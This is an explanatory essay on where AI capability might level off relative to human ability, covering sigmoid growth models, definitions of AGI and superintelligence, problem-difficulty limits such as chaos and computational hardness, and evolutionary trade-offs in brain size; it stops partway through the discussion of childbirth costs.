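# Where AI Capability Might Level Off: Near Human Ability or Far Above It

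## What a plateau is, and what counts as human level

The capability of an AI system is how well it performs a stated range of tasks on a stated measure. On most measures in use, the best systems have improved quickly for about a decade. No technology improves at that pace forever, and many have followed an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. The level at which the curve flattens is its plateau. Few people who study AI doubt that its capability will flatten somewhere, but they disagree about where, relative to human ability. If the plateau is near the abilities of capable people, AI would amount to a very large supply of additional skilled workers. If it is far above them, AI systems would do intellectual work that no person could do and few could check.

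*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the first AI system able to do science and engineering across the board would vastly outperform people, either immediately or very soon. In an April 2023 exchange about the post, a commenter named Andy expected slower progress. He wrote that to improve, such a system would still need more resources, including energy, capital, bandwidth, cooling, private knowledge, robotic hands and legal permission. He predicted a series of overlapping sigmoid curves, each flattening as another that drew on different resources took over.

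A second commenter asked why those curves should level off, even at first, anywhere near human ability. The human brain is limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's hips, the body can spare only so much energy, and evolution shaped the brain's design only loosely. AI systems have different limits. Andy replied that he meant temporary plateaus and was making a claim about the speed of progress. He agreed that AI would eventually reach quite a high level.

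The questioner then narrowed the discussion to the curve that first produces a system capable of general scientific work, and asked how likely that curve is to flatten far above the best humans. One reason to doubt it is that some problems may be irreducibly complex, and so may stop a first-generation machine at about the point where they stop people. But people can already outline many remarkable technologies, and seem to lack only enough smart workers, with enough resources, to fill in the details. A system that engineers optimise directly for intelligence may also, on average, flatten higher than a brain that evolution shaped for survival. These arguments are only sketches, and nobody in the exchange offered data, but they are the right place to start if one is careful about what "flatten" and "human" mean.

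### The logistic curve

The standard sigmoid is the logistic curve, which solves the equation

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Here A is capability at time t, k is the proportional rate at which capability would grow if nothing held it back, and K is the level at which growth stops. While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and capability grows exponentially at the rate k. Growth in absolute terms is fastest at A = K/2. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and the curve flattens.

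Now put human level on the same scale and call it H. The view that AI will flatten near human ability is the view that K is only a little larger than H. If K is 1.1 times H, then by the time the system draws level with people its proportional growth has dropped to about 9 per cent of k. If K is ten times H, the system passes human level still growing at 90 per cent of k, and nothing in the curve marks the moment. The whole disagreement is about the ratio K/H, and the equation puts no constraint on it. (Nor is K easy to estimate from data that end before the bend.)

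The date at which growth slows is easy to confuse with the level at which it slows. To get the level from a prediction that progress will slow in a given year, one also needs an estimate of how far capability will have climbed by then. If capability follows a logistic curve with ceiling K and growth rate k, starting from a low value A₀, it reaches its midpoint at time (1/k) ln(K/A₀ − 1). Multiplying K by ten delays the midpoint by roughly 2.3/k, which is a little over three of the initial doubling times. Doubling k halves the time to the midpoint without changing K.

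People make the slide in both directions. Another commenter under Bensinger's post objected that most of his points supported a high upper bound on intelligence, while his thesis was about a fast rate of improvement. The commenter noted that physics would allow skyscrapers far taller than today's, but nobody infers that heights will suddenly jump from about 500 metres to 50,000. In the opposite direction, *Strengthening the Argument for Intrinsic AI Safety*, a forum post that makes the strongest case it can for a position its author does not hold, starts from logistic growth and argues that returns to AI will diminish. It concludes that many AI systems would end up roughly equal in capability and would have to cooperate with one another and with people. Systems that had all reached the same K would be equal to one another, but they would be equal to humans only if K were near H, which requires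 a separate argument.

Whether a later method restarts growth is a separate question, which the airspeed record illustrates. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Scott Alexander, 2026) describes the record passing through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limit, and then a better technology replaced it. The last generation, ramjets, reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour. That record still stands, which Alexander attributes to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop a successor. On this account, airspeed plateaued several times as it rose, and the plateau that has lasted is due as much to cost and demand as to physics.

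A history of this kind is roughly a sum of logistic curves:

A(t) = Σ Kᵢ / (1 + exp(−kᵢ(t − tᵢ)))

Each term represents one method, and tᵢ is the time when method i is halfway to its limit. Capability stays near K₁ until the next method starts to add to it. If the methods overlap enough, as Andy expected, the plateaus may be too short to notice, and the sum looks like one steady rise.

"Plateau" can therefore mean two different levels. The first plateau is the level at which the methods that first produce a generally capable system stop yielding large gains, before new methods take over. The ultimate ceiling is the highest capability that physics, logic and the tasks themselves permit. Andy and his questioner more or less agreed that the ceiling is high. Their question was about the first plateau, which could be near human level even if no one will approach the ceiling for centuries.

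The same gap weakens arguments that rely only on the existence of limits. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), concedes that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus but argues that these need not be near the human range. That is correct. Its supporting example is that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees, though the two also differ in many ways that no single number captures. This shows that one kind of mind can far surpass another, but not that the methods that first match human ability will go on to far surpass it.

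### Which humans, and with what tools

H also covers a range of values. Someone who has never touched a piano and a concert pianist both play at a human level. The human range, which is the distance between ordinary and best individual performance, is wide on many tasks, and a plateau could fall anywhere inside it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out several thresholds for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities. One requires a system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another requires it to match a well-educated adult across the core domains of cognition. A much stricter one requires it to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. A system could pass the educated-adult test and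 still be far worse than a good surgeon or number theorist in their own fields.

Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework divides this spread into levels, from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". It treats performance (how good a system is) separately from generality (how many kinds of task it can do). The levels correspond to human percentiles, although *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, finds that the mapping from percentile to level needs further specification.

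*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later text from the same company, supplies the definitions that best fit the plateau question. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence (the paper's "ASI", artificial superintelligence) has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat that group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group had twenty thousand experts, the system would have to outdo 200,000 years of expert labour in about a year.

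The definition limits humans to the tools of 2010 because "human performance" rises whenever tools improve. People with computers, textbooks and search engines can do things they could not do without them. Without a cutoff date, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then asking it. Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative definition, which counts a system as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They set it aside, partly because the bar might then be much higher, since people who can use AI to amplify their own work might keep adding something for a long time.

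The gap between the two definitions matters for the dispute because it covers a wide range of ability. A system that performed at expert level in every field, and no higher in any, would be far above the median person and far below the ten-year group of experts. Genewein and colleagues say that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, and decline to give it a separate name. No human has ever been an expert in everything, so one could reasonably call a plateau at that level "near human" when comparing it with the best specialist in each field, or "well above human" when comparing it with any actual person.

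Operators can copy an AI system, which further complicates the comparison. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They judge it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least for collectives of AI systems. Someone could accept that judgement and still expect each *individual* system to stall at about the level of a competent person. They consider it an open question how much more a crowd of such systems could do than one, and the answer probably differs from task to task. Anyone making a claim about the plateau should specify the comparison: one system against one person, one system against a firm, or a very large number of copies against a firm.

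### Uneven capability

So far A has been one number, but a real system's ability varies unevenly across tasks. Researchers call this a "jagged frontier", and *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects several kinds of unevenness from recent work. AI assistance improves people's results on some types of task and worsens them on others. Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on particular benchmarks, additional reasoning steps sometimes lower accuracy, and performance can collapse as a problem becomes more complex.

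Mathematics is AI's obvious strength in late 2026. Genewein and colleagues cite a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI system generated, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. No mathematician produces that much work, though the volume doesn't show that the work is important, and the computer check covers only the formalised part. Genewein and colleagues also name weaknesses, including continual learning, the ability to go on acquiring skill from experience. The best systems remain worse at this than an ordinary employee, who usually improves within the first six months of a job. A present-day language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it can carry a lesson from one task to the next only through stored notes or other text it is given.

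*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a similar profile, using a framework of ten cognitive domains. Models such as ChatGPT excelled at mathematics, general knowledge, and reading and writing, but did poorly on long-term memory storage and speed. The low speed score is surprising, since Genewein and colleagues count fast reading and internal processing among the advantages of digital systems. Presumably the two papers use "speed" for different measures, which is a reason to insist that the measure be stated.

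A system can therefore be below, within and above the human range at the same time, depending on the task. Present systems already exceed people at many tasks but don't meet the definition of AGI given above because they are not general enough, so the first system to reach the human median on *most* tasks will almost certainly be superhuman at many others. If progress stopped there, observers would report a plateau at human level or far above it, depending on whether they looked at the system's weakest or strongest abilities. The view that AI will level off near human ability is only interesting if it concerns the abilities that open-ended work depends on, such as planning, judgement and learning on the job, rather than abilities like arithmetic, where computers surpassed people long ago.

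### What "far above" could mean

In another comment under Bensinger's post, a reader imagines an AI with 200 per cent of the intelligence of an average human, which improves until it hits an unforeseen roadblock at 248 per cent. These figures have no meaning until someone defines one per cent of human intelligence. We can say that one thing has twice as much of something as another only if we measure it on a scale with a true zero and equal steps, as we do with length. Scores on tests of ability generally don't form such a scale.

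A test score mostly gives information about order, and many scales preserve the same order. If we replace every score on a task with its base-ten logarithm, a system that outranked every person still does, but one that scored ten times the best human result is now ahead by only one point. The choice of scale can therefore change whether a system appears far above human level, even though it remains above it. The choice can also affect whether progress appears to level off. A system whose accuracy on an exam rises from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent seems to have stopped improving, although it now makes one-tenth as many mistakes.

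Combining results across tasks requires another arbitrary choice, because different methods can place the same system below human level or far above it. A hypothetical system might achieve half the typical human result on one task, exactly the typical result on a second and twenty times that result on a third. It is at half of human level if judged by its worst task, about 2.2 times human level by the geometric mean of the three ratios, and about 7.2 times by the ordinary mean.

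Percentiles avoid the problem within the human range because they only rank people, but once a system beats everyone, there is no higher percentile for it to reach. Genewein and colleagues are guided instead by the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. It puts every possible agent on one continuous scale. Nobody can compute it, however, and they do not use it literally. They also consider it an unsolved problem to design a finite, practical benchmark that measures general ability beyond the human level.

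Their imagined group of experts is useful because it expresses distance in units that mean something outside the test: how many people, how skilled, for how long, and with what equipment. For a given task, we can ask how large a group would be needed to match the system, and rescaling the test scores won't change the answer. On some tasks, perhaps no group could match it. On others, such as noughts and crosses, any attentive adult already plays perfectly, so a machine can't be far above human level.

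## Limits set by the difficulty of the problems

The most serious argument for a plateau near human level is that in much of science, engineering and forecasting, as in noughts and crosses, extra intelligence stops helping sooner than one might expect. On this view, talented people with good tools have already done most of what intelligence alone can do in those fields, and the remaining problems are so difficult that a machine would get only a little further.

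The questioner under Bensinger's post had this in mind when he wrote that some problems might be irreducibly complex. (He did not mean the creationist claim of "irreducible complexity", that some biological structures could not have evolved step by step.) His idea is closer to *computational irreducibility*, which the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram set out in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead without simulating every day in between. Wolfram claims that many processes allow no such shortcut, so the only way to learn the outcome is to carry out the steps or wait for them to happen in nature.

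Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. A cell turns black if exactly one of two conditions held at the previous step: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. If the row starts with a single black cell, that cell's sequence of colours soon looks random. Wolfram suspects that finding its colour after n steps always takes work at least proportional to n. If he is right, a cleverer predictor would gain little, although a faster computer would still help.

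Searches that grow too fast, chaos, missing information, and experiments that can't be sped up might hold back every solver in a similar way. Genewein and colleagues include all four in a table of limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. The table also covers physical limits, such as the speed of light and the energy it takes to erase information, and logical ones, such as the halting problem (no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop). They add that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

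### Searches that grow too fast

Many problems require finding one good combination among a vast number. Suppose the search takes 2ⁿ steps, where n is the number of yes-or-no choices. A computer that can run B steps can then handle log₂B choices. A million is about 2²⁰, so a million times more computing adds about 20 choices. A system that could handle 60 choices could then handle about 80, and another millionfold increase would raise that to about 100.

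The P versus NP problem is the question of whether such searches are ever unavoidable. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. P contains those that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast general method. The question was still open on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) mentioned it.

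Beliefs about hardness can be wrong, however, and a prominent one appears to have collapsed in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether any choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which involves three variables. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that it is false. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, OpenAI's algorithm takes

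2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n, which is what the hypothesis ruled out.

Fortnow had not checked the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis had been disproved. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which relays reporting by WIRED, notes, however, that researchers had not yet independently verified the proofs. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at Santa Barbara, told WIRED that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

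The new algorithm helps much less with problems of the size that anyone can solve. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the unspecified constant in the formula, the exponent is n times log log n / √log n. For every n from 16 to 65,536, that multiplier is 1 or slightly more, which is no improvement on 2ⁿ. It falls to one half only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Fortnow also points out that the algorithm offers nothing new for some other famous problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through n places), for which the best methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. A better idea thus overcame a limit that experts had relied on for a quarter of a century, but at practical sizes extra computing still helps about as little as before.

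AI systems have also produced proofs that some limits are real. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the permanent, which is a quantity defined much like the determinant of a matrix. Efficient methods exist for computing determinants, but the proofs show that computing permanents by addition and multiplication takes a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix size. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, takes the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* as slight evidence that P and NP differ too. He had lowered his confidence in that from 97 to 95 per cent when the exponential time hypothesis fell, and raised it to 96 after the new proofs. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written proof-checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy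 VP ≠ VNP*, but no full check by independent mathematicians was yet on public record.

Matrix multiplication may show how close people had come to a limit, which is unusual. The time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. The method taught in school has ω = 3, and by 2024 half a century of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports an OpenAI proof that the lowest possible value is exactly 9/4. If the proof is right, people had covered more than four-fifths of the distance from 3 to the limit. But they were nowhere near proving what the limit was. Aaronson had not expected even a proof that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than a proof that P and NP differ.

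### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a description of today's weather double every d days, an initial error e₀ becomes e₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance E, which happens when

t = d log₂(E/e₀)

If forecast errors double every two days, making measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by about 20 days (2 × log₂1000). Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. The returns are poor, but with enough precision a forecaster could in principle predict as far ahead as desired.

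The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think the real atmosphere is harder to predict. In *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion* (1969), he argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger scales. Each refinement of the measurements therefore adds less lead time than the last. In a standard model of turbulence, each halving of the smallest measurable feature adds only about 63 per cent as much lead time as the previous halving, so the total gain never exceeds about 2.7 times the gain from the first halving, however fine the measurements become. With the constants Lorenz chose, the limit on prediction was about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

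The usual estimate of two weeks as the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, which relied on a model whose errors doubled in about five days. Far better models have since given roughly the same limit. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran high-resolution global models from almost identical starting conditions and watched the runs diverge. They put the range of useful forecasts at about 10 days and estimated that starting conditions ten times more accurate would extend it by as much as five days.

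In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week figure. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that learned to forecast from decades of reconstructed weather. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how a small change to the starting conditions would have reduced the error. They made the change and repeated the process. They did this for two forecasts from each day of 2020. The adjusted starting conditions cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

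Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting point requires knowing the later weather. The experiment tests only whether *some* plausible starting point leads to a good long forecast. The adjustments might also partly cancel GraphCast's own mistakes rather than correct the description of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim tested this by feeding the adjusted conditions to a different network, Pangu-Weather. The improvement there peaked at 21 per cent, at four days, so less than half of the correction carried over to the second model.

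Another difficulty is that neural networks of this kind may not reproduce the rapid error growth that Lorenz described. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that tiny initial errors in Pangu-Weather did not grow as rapidly as in physics-based models. A model without that growth will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim's result is a good reason to be less confident in the two-week limit, but it is only weak evidence that reliable 30-day forecasts are possible. Even if the true limit is 30 days, it will apply to any forecaster, however intelligent.

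### Missing information

Chaos at least leaves some return to better measurement. When the relevant facts are not in the data at all, more intelligence gains nothing. Let Y be the outcome, X the information available, and f(X) any prediction. The average squared error is then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes vary among cases that look identical in the data. No choice of f affects it. The second term measures how far the prediction is from the best one that the data allow. A more capable predictor can shrink the second term to zero, but it cannot reduce the error any further.

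*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the best-known attempt to find such a limit in human lives. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, and covered 4,242 families with nearly 13,000 variables from birth to age nine. Using these data, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families to learn from and kept others back for scoring.

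The winning entries explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. A simple regression using four predictors that the organisers chose in advance did almost as well. Errors depended much more on the family than on the method, and teams using very different techniques tended to be wrong about the same children.

A large irreducible error would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the error is irreducible. About 2,100 families is a small sample for learning from 13,000 variables, and the teams had only the methods of 2017. For *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families at length to find out why the predictions had failed. They attributed some of the error to important events that happened after the last survey and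 to things that mattered but that the survey had never asked about. This error was irreducible. The rest was learning error, which larger samples and better methods could reduce. They concluded that many tasks like this one will likely have poor predictions even with large datasets and complex algorithms, but they could not say how much of the error in the challenge came from each source.

The Challenge is probably the best evidence for a low ceiling on any task people care about, but that ceiling is specific to its dataset. A social worker who visits a family every week knows things the survey did not record, and so would an AI system with access to their conversations. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about forecasting world events, where much of what matters has not yet happened.

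There is also a theoretical limit on how much a learner can get from the data it has. Genewein and colleagues describe Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. Averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, no other predictor makes a smaller total error. No computer can run this method exactly, but it shows that the limit exists. Nobody has shown that human learning is close to it.

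### Experiments that must run in real time

Scientists can run experiments to get missing information, but many experiments take a fixed amount of time. Testing whether a drug improves five-year survival takes at least five years. Genewein and colleagues count organisms, economies and societies among the systems that nobody can yet simulate precisely enough to avoid waiting for real-world results. An AI system might propose a new biological mechanism in seconds, but the time needed to confirm it depends on how fast cells grow and chemicals react.

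A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. If a fraction w of a project's time goes on waiting that no one can shorten, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times faster. Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thought and six of waiting. Then w is 0.6, and even infinitely fast thought makes the project only 1.67 times faster. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the maximum gain is tenfold.

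In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of thinking power holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how to stop ageing just by thinking about the existing literature. This is probably right, but researchers can reduce the time they spend waiting for results. If they choose better experiments, they need fewer rounds of them, and they can run many at once. They can also look for early signs that predict a slow outcome, as doctors do when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. We don't know how much a more intelligent researcher could cut the waiting, and the answer will differ a great deal between fields such as particle physics and paediatrics.

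### Whether the limits fall near people

All four mechanisms flatten returns for any solver. The argument for a near-human plateau also requires that people have already reached the flat part. Kelly suggests that they may have. He reasons that intelligence must have a limit because nothing else in the physical world is infinite, and he asks what evidence rules out a limit at or just above the human level. It's a fair question, but he gives no evidence that the limit is close, and it could be finite and still be far above us.

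The philosopher David Chalmers considers the same possibility in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His main argument is that if people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build a better one, and so on. This could fail if humans are at or near an upper limit in what he calls intelligence space. Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation impose limits, but sees little reason to think that human thought is close to them. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit. He distinguishes this obstacle from two others. More intelligent minds might be possible but too difficult for humans to design, or each generation might improve on the last by less and less.

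Chalmers argues that if the limit could be anywhere, it would be an odd coincidence to find it just above human ability. A defender of the near-human view can reply that the coincidence is less odd if returns are logarithmic, because solvers with enormously different resources then get similar results. If each yes-or-no choice in a problem doubles the number of options to check, a million times more computing handles only about 20 more choices. This reply has some force, but a system that starts with a very large advantage can keep a large lead despite poor returns. A person who checks one option a second gets through 3,600 in an hour, or about 2¹², which is enough for a problem with 12 choices. A computer that checks 10¹⁸ options a second gets through about 2⁷² in the same hour, enough for 72 choices. The computer can therefore easily solve a problem with 40 choices that is far beyond the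 person, even though the difficulty grows at the same exponential rate for both.

A selection effect also makes difficulty always seem to begin where human ability ends, because the open problems in any field are the ones that people have not solved. A civilisation of much less able scientists would get the same impression from its own list of open problems, which would include many that we find easy. To find out whether a problem is hard for everyone or only for us, we need a different kind of solver to attempt it.

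Mathematics now offers such a test, and the result goes against the near-human view. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, some with machine-checkable proofs. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her. Aaronson cautioned that almost no human yet understood any of the proofs. If most of them are correct, many problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades were not close to an absolute limit. But chaos, missing data and slow experiments matter least in pure mathematics, so success there is weak evidence about medicine or economics.

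Theoretical results about how hard a problem is usually describe the worst case. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate methods often do very well with a small fraction of the computation the worst case requires, as chess programs do without being able to play provably perfect chess. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts an example from the travelling salesman problem in which the worst-case figure was no guide to the actual difficulty. The task was to find the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. A method that took 2ⁿ steps for n places would need a number of steps more than 7,500 digits long. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003, and by June researchers had shown that no route could be more than 69 units shorter. The proof that his route was the shortest possible came in May 2004, after a computation equivalent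 to about 85 years on a single machine.

This reply has limits too. Genewein and colleagues note that a useful negative result would have to identify problems that are hard *and* have no good approximate solutions, and that theory has produced far less of this kind. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, if correct, provides some results of this kind. It implies that for many optimisation problems, guaranteeing even slightly better results than a standard method (semidefinite programming) is as hard as solving any problem in NP. One of these is Max-Cut, which asks how to divide a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links, and if P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee more. However, this limit applies to guarantees that cover every possible network, and the networks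 engineers meet in practice may be much easier.

As the questioner under Bensinger's post observed, many useful technologies seem to need only more skilled labour, not a solution to a problem of this kind. For example, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If AI systems could do the work, they argue, a company might start 20 times as many of them within hours by diverting computers from other tasks, or within weeks by installing new ones. They limit this claim to the intellectual part of research, since the new researchers would still have to run experiments. The argument rests on the quantity of work rather than the quality of thought, so a system that levelled off at the ability of a good engineer could still produce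 a great deal of new technology if it were cheap enough to copy.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes an intermediate position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In economics, extra workers add less when something else, such as land or machinery, is in short supply, and Amodei proposes thinking about "the marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way. Even when intelligence is plentiful, he argues, other factors can slow the work, including the speed of the physical world, the need for data, laws and habits that constrain people, and the intrinsic complexity of some systems. He writes that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today. But he expects such an AI to gradually find ways around many of the other obstacles, for instance by designing faster experiments.

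Amodei guesses that AI could deliver in five to ten years the progress in biology and medicine that people would otherwise make in 50 to 100. By Amdahl's law, this tenfold speedup is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up at most a tenth of the time that biological research takes now. Amodei has no measurement of that share. His main evidence is that biologists could have made many important discoveries years earlier than they did. They had known of CRISPR, a set of repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn the defence system that contains it into a tool for editing genes. He thinks the field lacked insight during those years, rather than data or time. His estimate concerns the results of research, not the ability of the AI doing it. An AI far more capable than any biologist could still have to wait for slow experiments, such as those that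 follow mice into old age.

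## What human evolution says about the ceiling

Chaos, missing data and slow experiments would hold back any solver, but they do not explain why human ability stopped rising where it did. Evolution could explain this without any limit on intelligence itself. Natural selection spreads traits that help their carriers leave descendants. A cleverer animal may find more food, but it also has to feed a bigger brain, survive a riskier birth and spend longer growing up. Greater intelligence therefore spreads only while it adds more surviving offspring than these drawbacks take away. On this account, human ability stopped rising where the gains and losses balanced for our species. AI systems have different drawbacks, so their ability should level off at a different point.

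The questioner under Bensinger's post had this argument in mind when he guessed that a machine optimised for intelligence would, on average, level off at a higher level of intelligence than a brain.

### A model of the trade-off

Let I stand for the amount of brain an animal has, and suppose that its reproductive success is

F(I) = b ln(I) − cI

Here b sets how much intelligence helps, and c is the burden of each unit in food, danger and time. The slope of F is b/I − c, which is positive while I is below b/c and negative above it, so selection raises I until it reaches b/c. If b is 100 and c is 1, selection stops at 100. A system with the same b but a c of 0.1 would stop at 1,000.

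The logarithm already builds in diminishing returns, since each doubling of I adds the same benefit. But returns could diminish faster, with the benefit levelling off as b(1 − e^(−I/s)), where a smaller s means it levels off sooner. Selection then stops increasing I at s ln(b/(cs)), and a tenfold fall in c, the burden of each unit of I, adds only 2.3s. An animal already at 10s would move to 12.3s, a gain of less than a quarter. Nobody has measured the benefit curve for our ancestors. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) notes that researchers disagree about what caused the human brain to grow.

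The units are as arbitrary as those of test scores. An increase in I from 100 to 1,000 is an increase of only 4.6 to 6.9 in its natural logarithm. "Tenfold" therefore applies only to the quantity that the cost is proportional to, such as neurons or computing power. The model predicts how much of that quantity is worth having, but not how much better a system with ten times as much would do at medicine or mathematics.

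The benefit of added capability also differs between brains and machines. AI companies add capability as long as customers will pay for it, and customers pay for abilities that did little to help foragers raise children. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), a chapter on human enhancement, points out that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. The benefit b of mathematical ability may therefore have been close to zero for most of human evolution.

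### What a large brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's body mass and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that most mammals spend 3 to 4 per cent of their resting energy on the brain, and monkeys and apes about 8 per cent. It gives a share of roughly 87 per cent for human newborns and 44 per cent for five-year-olds. Estimates for children vary, but all are high.

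The human brain uses a lot of energy because it has so many neurons, each of which uses a typical amount. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and people. The number of neurons differed by a factor of about 1,200 between the smallest brain and the largest, but the glucose used per neuron differed by a factor of only 1.4. She estimates that a brain needs about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. A human brain, with 86 billion, needs about 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts.

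The sample is only six species, but the result fits the model's assumption that cost rises in proportion to I, at least if I is the number of neurons and cost is the energy they use. Doubling the number of neurons would require another 516 kilocalories a day, about a quarter of a modest adult diet. It is much less clear whether any useful ability would double too. Bostrom and Sandberg report a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans, so differences in size account for only about 11 per cent of the variation in ability.

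Other species show that the balance shifts when costs and benefits do. Bostrom and Sandberg mention that bats that hunt in open places, where flying takes a lot of energy and finding prey takes little thought, have relatively small brains. In our own genus, average brain volume rose from about 600 cubic centimetres in *Homo habilis* to 1,350 in people today, but the growth wasn't steady. *From fossils to mind* (2023) notes that two later species, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, had less than half our brain mass.

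The other drawback of a large brain that people usually mention is childbirth. Supposedly, walking upright favours a narrow pelvis but a large brain needs a wide one, so human babies have to be born before their heads grow too big, which is why they are so helpless. Anthropologists call this the obstetrical dilemma.

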